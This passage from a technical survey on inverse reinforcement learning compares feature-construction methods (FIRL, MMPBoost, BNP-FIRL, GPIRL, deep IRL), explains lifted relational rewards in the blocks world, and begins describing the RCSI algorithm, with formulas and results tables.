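A tree sends every state to one leaf, so exactly one of FIRL's features is true in any state. This suits a reward with exceptions to exceptions but not one in which separate effects add up. Take the system administrator who earns money for each of 20 working machines. If several features can be true at once, 20 one-atom features are enough. A single tree needs 2<sup>20</sup> leaves, as many as the full reward table has entries, because it has to test all 20 machines before it can give the total.

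### MMPBoost and the highway results

An alternative way to construct features extends Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), which learns weights on given features so that the expert's path costs less than any other path by a margin. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007) introduce MMPBoost, which adds new features in a loop. After fitting the weights, the algorithm plans the best path under the current costs, with a bonus for leaving the expert's path. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states on the planned path from states on the expert's path, and adds the classifier's output on every state as a new feature. This feature can raise the cost of states the planner wrongly visited and lower the cost of those the expert visited.

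This worked well with human demonstrators. In one experiment, people drew routes on overhead images, and the only inputs were the greyscale image, blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear MMP produced little more than straight lines, while the first feature that MMPBoost added was largely a road detector. In another experiment, a human operator drove a large robot across rough terrain by remote control. On 301 examples from these drives, a few rounds of boosting gave a lower average loss than a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests, although the learner started from the engineers' own feature maps.

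The highway is harder for MMPBoost. Levine and colleagues compared it with FIRL on two driving styles. Both experts prefer high speeds, but the "lawful" one avoids them in the right-hand lane and the "outlaw" one avoids them near police cars. In the table below, "wrong actions" is how often a learned policy's choice differs from the expert's, and "distance" is how far its feature expectations are from the expert's.

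| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, starting from speed 1 | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, starting from middle lane | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
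| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

MMP chooses almost as few wrong actions as FIRL, but the two policies drive very differently. FIRL's policy stays close to the expert's speed, while MMP's drives a short distance and then slows to speed 1. A policy can agree with the expert in most states and still make the wrong choice in the few that set its speed for the rest of the drive. The distance between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's reflects this better, and on the lawful task it is over four times as large for MMP as for FIRL. Average speed can also be misleading. The MMPBoost variant that starts from the speed-1 feature matches the lawful expert's average exactly, but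 videos of its policy show it sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane.

Standard MMPBoost does no better than MMP here. It starts with every atomic feature and cannot discard irrelevant ones, and Levine and colleagues attribute its poor result to the number of irrelevant features. For the two variants in the table, they started the algorithm with one feature and let its classifiers add others. They expected the speed-1 feature to work best because they knew that the other methods wrongly drove at that speed. Even so, both variants broke the experts' main rules. MMPBoost's classifiers also learn from only two paths at a time, whereas FIRL's optimization step covers the whole state space. The comparison comes from FIRL's developers, but they gave MMPBoost a favourable start.

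### BNP-FIRL: a prior over lists of conjunctions

FIRL's constraints require every demonstrated action to be optimal, so the reward must make even the expert's mistakes optimal. Choi and Kim's BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric FIRL) drops both these constraints and the tree. It extends Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL with a prior over lists of conjunctions, which serve as the reward features. Several features can be true in the same state, and their weights add up.

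The prior has to generate an unknown number of composite features. Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process, a probability distribution over binary tables with no fixed number of columns. The first customer at an endless buffet takes a random number of dishes, with mean $\nu$. Customer $i$ takes each previously tried dish with probability $n/i$, where $n$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a random number of new dishes, with mean $\nu/i$. In BNP-FIRL the customers are atoms and the dishes are composite features, so an atom that takes a dish becomes part of that conjunction. For $M$ atoms, the expected number of composites is $\nu(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M)$, or about $4\nu$ when $M = 31$. This number grows only logarithmically with $M$, although the number of possible conjunctions grows exponentially.

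Two more random choices complete a conjunction. A fair coin decides, separately for each composite, whether an atom appears as it is or negated. Each atom also has a switch that can remove it from every composite at once. The prior can favour leaving most switches off, so a designer can include many atoms that may turn out to be irrelevant. Writing $x_m$ for the switch of atom $\psi_m$, $Z_{mk}$ for its membership in composite $k$, and $\tilde\psi_m^{(k)}$ for the atom after the coin toss, the reward is

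$$R = \sum_k w_k \phi_k, \qquad \phi_k = \bigwedge_{m:\; x_m = 1,\; Z_{mk} = 1} \tilde\psi_m^{(k)}$$

and the posterior over features and weights, given the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, is

$$P(\phi, w \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(\phi)\, P(w) \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} P(a \mid s, R)$$

where $P(a \mid s, R)$ is Ramachandran and Amir's softmax likelihood. Under it, an expert's occasional mistake makes a reward less probable without ruling it out.

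Computing this posterior directly is impractical, so the algorithm samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits candidates in proportion to their probability. In each round it redraws the switches, negations and memberships one at a time, according to how well each of the two possible values fits the behaviour. It also proposes new single-atom composites and small changes to each weight, and accepts or rejects each proposal by comparing probabilities. As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, each change to the reward requires solving the MDP again. With 31 atoms and four composites, one round has just over 300 updates, though updates to an atom whose switch is off don't change the reward.

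For planning, Choi and Kim average the reward over all samples. They can't average the features because samples contain different numbers of them, so they display the features from the most probable sample. The displayed formulas therefore don't exactly represent the reward that produces the policy. Budhraja and Oates note that the averaged reward is significantly better at matching the expert's actions.

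### The objectworld test

On a 32 × 32 objectworld with the true reward given above, BNP-FIRL found four features. Let $c$ be true when an object of colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward, is less than 9 cells away. The learned reward is

$$8.61\,(p \wedge q) \;-\; 11.53\,(p \wedge \neg q) \;-\; 7.29\,(p \wedge \neg q \wedge c) \;+\; 0.51\,(\neg c)$$

The first two conjunctions are exactly those in the true reward. The other two contain the irrelevant colour, and their effect becomes clear once we add up the terms that are true in each situation:

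| Situation | True reward | Learned reward, colour 3 near | Learned reward, colour 3 far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| $p$ without $q$ | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| not $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The optimal policy doesn't depend on the overall scale of the reward, so we can divide the "colour 3 near" column by 8.61. This gives 1, −2.19 and 0, which is close to the true values. In the other column, after subtracting the 0.51 that applies everywhere, the penalty is only 1.34 times the bonus, when it should be twice the bonus. A circle of radius 9 covers about a quarter of the grid, so if there are several objects of colour 3, most cells probably fall under the more accurate "colour 3 near" column.

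FIRL needed 21 features for the same problem and performed worse. Choi and Kim attribute the worse performance mainly to FIRL's limit of one feature per state. That limit can't be the whole explanation, because a tree with three leaves represents this reward exactly. FIRL's constraints may well contribute, since many different rewards make the demonstrated actions optimal, and the one the optimization step returns can vary in ways that take extra leaves to fit.

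Choi and Kim measured performance by the expected value difference, which is how much value an agent loses under the true reward, averaged over all states, by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. They trained on ten random grids and tested transfer on ten more for each, with new object positions and colours. They compared BNP-FIRL with FIRL and GPIRL. GPIRL, from *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), fits a nonlinear reward without writing out any formula. When the expert acted optimally, BNP-FIRL did better than FIRL and about as well as GPIRL. When the expert chose at random 20% of the time, BNP-FIRL did better than both, and Choi and Kim suspect that BNP-FIRL's likelihood is the reason.

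The order was different in GPIRL's own tests, which did not include BNP-FIRL. Levine and colleagues drew the demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, which GPIRL also assumes, and GPIRL consistently beat FIRL and linear maximum-entropy IRL. FIRL learned an overly complex reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal. FIRL therefore does poorly with imperfect experts under both kinds of noise, but the ranking of GPIRL and BNP-FIRL may depend on the kind of noise.

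On the 31-atom highway, the expert drove as fast as possible but avoided speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. BNP-FIRL again beat FIRL and was slightly worse than GPIRL. BNP-FIRL and GPIRL learned rewards that looked very similar to the true one, while FIRL's reward looked very different.

### San Francisco taxi drivers

Objectworld has a known true reward. To test on behaviour without one, Choi and Kim selected GPS traces of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, 1,137 miles in all. The states are 20,531 road segments, and the actions are the turns available at each intersection. Each trip has its own destination, where the reward is zero, and all trips share the same negative weights elsewhere. The 18 atoms describe the road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it is one-way, and the angle of the turn.

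The task was to predict trips left out of the training data. Turn accuracy is the share of intersections where a method picked the driver's action, and route accuracy is the share of distance on the correct road segments.

| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set from feature counts | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL, single best reward | 84.97% | 46.87% |
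| BNP-FIRL, single best sample | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 86.28% | 48.70% |

Maximum-entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL used all the atomic features without conjunctions. Bayesian IRL has the same likelihood as BNP-FIRL, so it is the best baseline for judging what the conjunctions add. They add 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for turns and 1.8 for routes. If we treat the reported errors as independent, the lead on routes is only about one and a half times its standard error. A simple count of features, without IRL, was more accurate than maximum-entropy IRL. Choi and Kim left out FIRL and GPIRL because they found no straightforward way to adapt either method to many trips with different destinations and a shared reward.

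The learned features help explain why the gain is so small:

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| −2.40 | hard left turn |
| −1.98 | highway, and not secondary street, not below 20 mph, not soft right turn, not straight |
| −1.38 | above 40 mph |
| −0.41 | not highway, and not one-way |
| −0.27 | highway |
| −0.24 | not straight |
| −0.21 | not below 20 mph, and not two lanes, not one-way |
| −0.12 | 20–30 mph |
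| −0.11 | primary street |

Six of the nine features are a single atom or its negation, so the reward is mostly linear. The clearest exception is the second feature, which penalises every turn on a highway except a soft right, which takes a driver onto an exit ramp. A linear reward cannot make the penalty for a soft right depend on the type of road.

Going straight on a two-way, two-lane primary street with a 20–30 mph limit has a cost of 0.41 + 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.64 per segment. On a one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph, the cost is 1.38 + 0.27 = 1.65. Choi and Kim attribute the apparent dislike of highways to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. The higher cost may also partly reflect distance if highway segments tend to be longer, since none of the atoms records segment length.

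### Nonlinear rewards without formulas

GPIRL uses the designer's features, but replaces the list of conjunctions with a measure of similarity between states. For two states with feature values $x$ and $x'$, its basic form is

$$k(x, x') = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \lambda_m (x_m - x'_m)^2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall variance of the reward and $\lambda_m$ is the importance of feature $m$. The reward is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at similar states are likely to be similar. GPIRL learns rewards at a set of reference states, together with the $\lambda_m$, and interpolates to all other states, including those of a new environment. Its prior pushes most of the $\lambda_m$ towards zero. The surviving ones indicate which features matter, but there is no formula for how they combine.

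The original objectworld gave each object an inner and an outer colour, and only two of the outer colours mattered. Given at least 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. On the highway, it did only modestly better than earlier methods in the training environment but much better on new stretches of road. Levine and colleagues infer that the earlier methods had found a reasonable reward expressed in the wrong features. GPIRL also reproduced the intended driving more accurately than the other methods when learning from human demonstrations. But the demonstrators were trying to follow a rule about police vehicles that the researchers had chosen, so this experiment tests how GPIRL handles human imprecision, not whether it can learn human preferences. Levine and colleagues add that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and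 that maximum-entropy IRL should do about as well when good features are already known.

The cost of GPIRL grows with the cube of the number of reference states, and a complicated reward needs many of them. This is one reason why Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network instead. The network takes the features of a state and returns its reward $R_\theta(s)$. Ziebart and colleagues' training rule needs only one extra factor:

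$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \frac{\partial R_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, $\mu_{\mathcal{D}}(s)$ is how often the expert visits state $s$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often the current model does. Training raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the model. The factor at the end, which backpropagation supplies, translates this into changes to the network's parameters. With a single linear layer, the rule reduces to the original method. Each update still requires an approximate solution to the MDP.

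Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of conjunctions is always piecewise constant, whereas a network can also represent rewards that vary smoothly. They report that their method matches the best earlier methods on existing benchmarks and outperforms them on a new benchmark with a highly varying reward. A network with convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring cells, can also learn spatial features directly from raw grids. *Watch This* (2016) applies the approach to path planning in cities, using sensor measurements as input.

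Choosing atoms in advance is hard. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, consider it impossible to specify every relevant feature for a real-world task. But they also see a difficulty with deep IRL on raw states, because the robot then has to learn which features matter as well as how to combine them. They instead have people teach the robot individual features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) keeps the reward explicit without any supplied atoms. It builds the reward from a small number of nonlinear functions of the state, using only states from the expert's trajectories.

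### Fixed atoms and a changing set of objects

According to the FIRL paper's abstract, the constructed features can transfer a reward to any new environment in which the component features are well defined. Objectworld meets this condition because of how the designer wrote its atoms. The atom "the nearest object of colour 1 is less than 3 cells away" is true whenever at least one such object is that close, whatever its name and however many others there are. The designer has built this statement about all the objects into the atom, and the learner can't break it down. On the highway, for example, no conjunction of atoms about the nearest vehicle of each kind can distinguish one police car within two lengths from three.

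In the blocks world, conjunctions of atoms that name particular blocks, such as on(a, b), can express the stack reward, which a weighted sum of the atoms alone could not. For five blocks, this reward is the sum of 120 features with weight 1, one for each order of the tower. One of these features is on(a, b) ∧ on(b, c) ∧ on(c, d) ∧ on(d, e). The unstack reward needs only one conjunction, which is true when all five blocks are on the floor.

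When a sixth block, f, is added, these conjunctions give the same wrong rewards as the flat table that ignored f, because none of them mentions f. With six blocks, the stack reward needs 720 conjunctions of five atoms each. Unless the designer supplies a condition such as "every block is on the floor" as an atom, a method can learn it only by using rewards with variables and quantifiers, which can refer to all the blocks without naming any.

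## Rewards stated over objects and relations

Variables and quantifiers need something to range over, so the model of the environment has to contain objects. Two kinds of MDP provide them.

### Relational and object-oriented MDPs

In a relational MDP, a state is a set of true ground atoms. A ground atom is a predicate applied to named objects, such as on(a, b), and any atom missing from the set is false. Actions also take objects as arguments; for example, move(a, b) puts a on b. Transition rules use variables, so a single rule covers every such move: if X and Y are both clear, move(X, Y) makes on(X, Y) true.

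A relational MDP is a template that produces a factored MDP for any fixed set of objects. Each factored MDP describes a single environment and has one yes-or-no variable per ground atom, so adding an object adds variables.

An object-oriented MDP describes a state as a collection of objects, each with a class and attribute values. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with Taxi, a 5 × 5 grid in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi, the passenger and the destination have coordinates, and the passenger also has an attribute for whether they are in the taxi. There are also 26 wall objects. Relations follow from the attributes. For example, touchN(taxi, wall) is true when a wall lies directly north of the taxi. Diuk and colleagues prefer to start from attributes because an agent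 can perceive them directly, without a designer introducing predicates. They define the effects of a relation for whole classes, so every wall stops the taxi in the same way.

A factored model of Taxi can record that the taxi's next row depends on its current row, but a learner still has to find out what happens in each row separately. For moves east and west, the walls make the outcome depend on both coordinates, which gives 25 cases. DOORMAX, the object-oriented learner, only has to discover that "north" adds 1 to the row unless touchN holds. It learned an optimal policy for six test states in 529 steps, compared with 1,676 for a factored learner that had two helpful hand-made features. On a 10 × 10 grid with 14 times as many states, DOORMAX took 821 steps and the factored learner took 19,866.

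These results are about transitions, which DOORMAX assumes are deterministic. Diuk and colleagues leave the reward as an ordinary function of state and action. Their representation supplies the objects for a structured reward, but someone still has to choose the reward's form.

### The parts of a lifted reward

A lifted reward uses variables and quantifiers instead of object names, so it applies to any number of objects. Many such rewards fit the form

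$$R(s) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j\big(n_j(s)\big)$$

where $n_j(s)$ is the number of ways to assign objects to the variables of a formula $\psi_j$ that make it true in state $s$. The function $g_j$ turns this count into a feature. If $g_j$ is 1 for any count above zero, the feature means "there is an object such that …" ($\exists$). If $\psi_j$ describes a violation and $g_j$ is 1 only for a count of zero, the feature means "for all objects …" ($\forall$). If $g_j$ returns the count itself, every match adds the same amount to the reward. All matching objects share the weight $w_j$, so evidence about one red block affects the reward inferred for every red block.

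Exchanging the names of two objects cannot change the value of a formula that contains no names. Using such a formula as the reward therefore assumes that the expert's preferences depend only on the objects' properties and relations. If the expert wants a particular mug on a particular shelf, the formula can express this preference only if it names the mug or includes a property that no other mug has.

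In the blocks world without colours, the assumption means that only the heights of the towers matter. Five blocks allow seven combinations of heights, from one tower of five to five towers of one, so the reward table shrinks from 501 entries to seven. For fifteen blocks, it shrinks from about 66 trillion entries to 176. But a table of heights doesn't carry over to a new number of blocks either. Six blocks have 11 combinations, none of which is in the table for five. Transfer also requires a formula or a count that is defined for any number of blocks.

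### The stack and unstack rewards in three notations

The stack reward is 1 when this formula is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\exists x\,\big[\text{clear}(x) \wedge \forall y\,(\text{clear}(y) \rightarrow y = x)\big]$$

Only blocks can be clear, and each tower has exactly one clear block, at the top. The formula therefore holds when there is a single tower. The unstack reward is 1 when everything that a block rests on is a floor:

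$$\forall x\, \forall y\,\big[\text{cube}(x) \wedge \text{on}(x, y) \rightarrow \text{floor}(y)\big]$$

The table compares these formulas with the flat and ground versions.

| | Flat table | Conjunctions of ground atoms | Lifted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, five blocks | 501 entries, 120 of them 1 | 120 conjunctions of four atoms | "exactly one block is clear" |
| Unstack, five blocks | 501 entries, one of them 1 | one conjunction of five atoms | "every block is on the floor" |
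| Stack, six blocks | 4,051 entries, 720 of them 1 | 720 conjunctions of five atoms | unchanged |
| Unstack, six blocks | 4,051 entries, one of them 1 | one conjunction of six atoms | unchanged |

The five-block conjunctions leave out block f, which causes errors in six-block states. The 120 stack conjunctions are true in 360 of these states, including 120 that should not be rewarded because f is beside the tower. They also miss the 480 complete towers in which f is between two other blocks. The unstack conjunction is true in six states, only one of which has every block on the floor.

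If blocks a and b swap names and nothing moves, a complete table or a complete list of conjunctions still gives the right rewards, because both tasks treat all blocks alike. But a learner that has only seen the expert build a-b-c-d-e might return the single conjunction on(a, b) ∧ on(b, c) ∧ on(c, d) ∧ on(d, e). After the swap, the same physical tower is b-a-c-d-e, so this conjunction gives it no reward, while the lifted formula still gives it 1.

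A reward can also use an object's name in place of a property. If a is the only red block and the expert wants the red block on the floor, on(a, floor) works until the swap and then rewards putting a different block there. The formula ∃x (red(x) ∧ on(x, floor)) still requires the red block to be on the floor. In *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) describe the same failure for a robot that moves things between coloured rooms. If the blue room is always room1 in training and room1 is green at test time, every command to take something to the blue room fails. Their system therefore outputs "the room that is blue" and looks up the room afterwards.

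### When a designer supplies the count

Rewards defined over ordinary feature vectors can also carry over between different numbers of objects. If the number of clear blocks is a feature, a regression tree can split it at 1 and recover the stack reward for any number of blocks. The objectworld atoms worked in the same way. Anyone who has thought of a lifted formula can compute its value in advance and add it to a feature vector, so a long enough vector can represent any reward that the relational language can.

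Munzer and colleagues' blocks world has six predicates. With two variables, these give 12 useful atoms, such as red(x) and on(x, y), and so up to 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 conjunctions. The designer does not have to think of the formula if a learner searches this space, as their RCSI algorithm does with relational regression trees. The learner can also find a feature that the designer did not anticipate.

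The designer could instead supply a few counts for the learner to combine, but separate counts don't record which object has which property. If a red block and a blue block form a tower, there is one clear block, one block on the floor, one red block and one blue block, whichever block is on top. No function of these four counts can give a higher reward when the red block is on top. A reward based on ∃x (red(x) ∧ clear(x)) can, because the same $x$ appears in both atoms.

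Shared variables matter for transitions too. A robot can't push a box east if there is a wall behind that box, but a wall behind some other box makes no difference. A learner that represents only "the robot touches a box" and "a box touches a wall" can't tell these cases apart. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier propositional object-oriented models can learn only some classes of tasks efficiently. Their deictic representation handles a broader range and can reuse learned transition dynamics without further training.

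The designer must still choose suitable predicates. For example, "clear" contains a quantifier, since it means that no block is on top, and without it the stack formula would need another level of nesting. A relational language also does not guarantee the right generalisation. After watching five blocks being unstacked, a learner that uses counts may conclude that the goal is to have five blocks on the floor, which is wrong for six blocks. A lifted language that can express "at least five" permits the same mistake.

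### Rewards and values shared by a class

The classes in Diuk and colleagues' model resemble those in an earlier planning paper by Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*. In such a model, all objects of a class can share one local reward function:

$$R(s) = \sum_{C} \sum_{o \in C} R_C\big(s[o],\, s[\text{neighbours of } o]\big)$$

where $C$ runs over the classes and $s[o]$ is the state of object $o$. For the ring of 20 computers, the factored reward with one term per adjacent pair had 80 entries. If all pairs share a table, it has four, whether the ring contains 20 machines or 200. An IRL method can then pool what it learns from every pair. The price is that it can no longer represent an administrator who cares more about the mail server, unless the mail server has its own class or attribute.

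The 2003 paper applies the same sharing to approximate value functions, so that a planner can work out the value of a machine's state in small networks and use it in larger ones without planning again. This is less reliable than reusing the reward. Suppose each working machine yields a reward of 1 per step and the administrator can reboot only one machine at a time. In a network of one, she can reboot a failed machine immediately, so the failure loses only one step of reward. In a network of 200, the failed machine may wait a long time for its turn. A failure therefore loses more reward in the larger network, although the reward per working machine is the same. The class-based value function doesn't carry over exactly, as the class-based reward does, which is an argument for learning the reward.

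### From English commands to rewards

*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman et al., 2015) combines IRL with object-oriented states to teach robots the meaning of commands. Earlier systems translated a command into a sequence of actions, which often worked only in the situation it was written for. This system translates the command into a reward function, and a planner then chooses the actions.

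For "take the block to the blue room", the lifted task is blockInRoom(b, r), and the binding constraints are that b is a block and r is a blue room. The task is the condition to bring about, while the constraints determine which objects can fill its variables. jmacglashan's *commandsToTasks*, the project's code and documentation, shows how the system learns from commands paired with demonstrations:

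1. IRL compares candidate rewards with each demonstration and gives every combination of lifted task and constraints a probability.
2. A language model trains on the commands, with these probabilities as weights. The supplied model is IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model, which treats the logical expression as a sentence in a second language.
3. Given a new command, the system finds a likely task and constraints, binds the variables to objects in the current environment, and plans.

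Nobody has to label a command with its reward, because the demonstration provides indirect evidence of what the command meant. The IRL step is often the slowest because it evaluates each demonstration under each candidate reward. The documentation recommends storing the results.

In the technical report *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues tested two language models on commands from a user study. MacGlashan and colleagues (2015) reported that what the system learned generalised to new environments and transferred to a robot with a different set of actions. The code's documentation gives an accuracy of about 85% on the training commands, which were collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Because the system was trained on those commands, the figure is weak evidence of how well it understands new ones.

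Arumugam and colleagues tested a related system. They showed people videos of ten tasks and collected 3,047 commands at three levels of detail, from "go north" to "bring the chair to the blue room". On held-out commands, IBM Model 2 identified the right reward and level 27% of the time, and a recurrent neural network did so 80% of the time. The 27% is not a score for MacGlashan and colleagues' whole system, because Arumugam and colleagues left out its models of tasks and behaviour. They note that the earlier results were better. They trained on commands already paired with the correct reward, so their experiment involved no IRL. Every video began from the same state, so the 80% measures the network's accuracy on new wordings, not on new rooms or objects.

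According to the documentation, the tasks and constraints in MacGlashan and colleagues' datasets are simple conjunctions of atoms. A conjunction with two variables can describe taking a block to the blue room, but not taking every block there when the number of blocks varies. A later paper, *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions*, uses lambda calculus, a richer logical language that allows comparisons such as "the largest room". *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* extends MacGlashan and colleagues' model to learn from a human trainer's rewards and punishments instead of demonstrations.

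### Clustering objects in a smart home

Grouping objects is another way to handle a changing set of them. Li and Meng (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home*, had a robot watch how a person kept a room comfortable. The robot tracked eight variables: the door, the person, the air-conditioner switches, the indoor temperature, and the temperature, humidity, wind and rain outside. The method clusters these by how strongly they correlate. Its reward is a weighted sum of basis functions, one for each combination of cluster states. A new object that correlates with an existing cluster can join it, so the reward may need new basis functions only when an object doesn't correlate with any cluster.

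Eight object states were grouped into five clusters, with 648 basis functions. The robot recorded 49 samples on the first day and updated its reward daily for a week, so it had about 343 samples, or roughly one for every two basis-function weights. The baseline memorised the states the person had found acceptable and moved towards the nearest one. The robot had no arm, so its choices of what to change were simulated. The learned reward was only slightly better than the baseline at judging whether a state was acceptable, but significantly better at choosing what to change.

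"Relational" here means correlations between particular objects, not formulas with variables. The weights are for combinations of clusters in one home, and the method does not indicate how to apply them in another. Li and Meng also acknowledge that the number of basis functions grows quickly and would be unmanageable for a home with 1,000 objects.

### The cost of predicates and matching

In the blocks world, the objects and the predicates that hold are given in advance, but a robot with a camera has to work them out. Any mistake in a predicate carries over into the reward built on it. Diuk and colleagues used clusters of colour to find the objects in the video game *Pitfall!*, which has simple graphics. Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*, train a neural network to recognise relations such as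 "left of" and "behind" in images of a table. The network needs images already divided into objects, along with human labels for some of the pairs. Three objects form six ordered pairs and twenty form 380, and in some pairs neither object is clearly to the left of the other. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, write that connecting language to perception and action has required either manual design or massive datasets, and propose a way to train agents without either.

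Evaluating a formula can take a lot of computation even when the predicates are perfect. A formula with $k$ variables has up to $n^k$ possible assignments of $n$ objects, so three variables and 20 objects give 8,000. A good search can skip most of them in easy cases, but deciding whether an arbitrary conjunction has a match is NP-complete, and a learner has to do this for many formulas in many states. With five blocks and the floor as objects, a two-variable conjunction has 36 possible assignments, so checking all 531,441 such conjunctions in each of the 501 five-block states would take about 9.6 billion checks.

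Arumugam and colleagues avoid repeated matching by binding "the room that is blue" to a particular room before planning. A lookup table is enough because rooms don't change colour and no two rooms have the same colour. If there were several chairs, resolving "the chair" would need a more elaborate method. Binding in advance doesn't work for "exactly one block is clear", since different blocks become clear as the agent moves them.

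Planning also remains slow. On the larger Taxi grid, DOORMAX needed 1.55 times as many steps as on the smaller one, but each step took 21 times as long. In the larger of Arumugam and colleagues' two simulated worlds, which had 2<sup>18</sup> states, a standard planner took more than 20 seconds on half the tasks. A planner that broke each task into subtasks and estimated distances to the goal took less than a second on 90% of them. Both planners received the same rewards, so the speedup came from the subtasks and the distance estimates.

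## Learning a relational reward by supervised learning

Slow planning is a much bigger problem for an IRL algorithm that plans again for every candidate reward than for an agent that plans once. Munzer and colleagues' algorithm, Relational Cascaded Supervised IRL (RCSI), learns the reward without planning. It solves two ordinary supervised learning problems, with an optimisation step in between. They present it as the first approach to IRL in relational domains. MacGlashan and colleagues' system for English commands also applied IRL to states made of objects, but it chose between candidate tasks, whereas RCSI builds the reward formula itself.

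### Why most flat methods did not fit

Munzer and colleagues argue that the usual weighted sum of fixed features does not suit states that are sets of logical facts. A weighted sum of lifted formulas would work for any number of blocks, but someone would have to choose the formulas before learning began, whereas RCSI is meant to find them.

The other obstacle is repeated planning, which is impractical with as many states as fifteen blocks allow.

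Klein and colleagues had already removed the inner planning from flat IRL, first with a 2012 algorithm that needed a linear reward and then with Cascaded Supervised IRL (CSI) in 2013, which removed that requirement. CSI chains a classifier and a regression method of the user's choice. RCSI extends CSI by using relational learners for both and adding a shaping step between them.

### Scoring the expert's actions

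RCSI first trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. The classifier gives every available action a score and picks the action with the highest one. For this step, Munzer and colleagues use TBRIL (tree-boosting for relational imitation learning), which Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains*, had developed to copy an expert's policy. TBRIL turns the scores $q(s,a)$ into probabilities with a softmax:

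$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)}}$$

It starts with equal scores and improves them in rounds. In each demonstrated state, the correction is $1 - P(a \mid s)$ for the expert's action and $-P(a \mid s)$ for every other action. Suppose block a stands beside the tower b-c-d-e and the expert puts a on b. The agent has four options: put a on b, put b on a, put b on the floor, or wait. At the start, each has a probability of one quarter, so the correction is +0.75 for the expert's move and −0.25 for each of the others.

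A regression tree then learns to predict these corrections, and TBRIL adds the tree's output to the scores. The tree is relational, meaning its tests contain variables. For a proposed move(X, Y), it might test whether Y is a block and whether X rests on the floor. So what it learns from putting a on b applies to any block on the floor and any block that could go underneath it. Each later tree predicts the corrections that are still needed. RCSI uses ten trees, each with at most four tests on any path.

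### Turning scores into rewards

A good classifier gives its highest score to the expert's action, just as the Q-function of the expert's reward does. CSI therefore treats the scores as a Q-function and looks for the reward that goes with them. Rearranging the Bellman optimality equation gives this reward directly:

$$R_q(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b q(s',b)$$

No planning is necessary because the scores already serve as the solution. If the classifier always agrees with the expert, the expert's policy is optimal for $R_q$.

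The formula uses the transition probabilities. When they are unknown, an observed transition from $s_i$ to $s'_i$ gives a sample of the reward:

$$\hat r_i = q(s_i,a_i) - \gamma \max_b q(s'_i,b)$$

The transitions don't have to come from the expert. Random ones are useful because they include moves that a good expert never makes.

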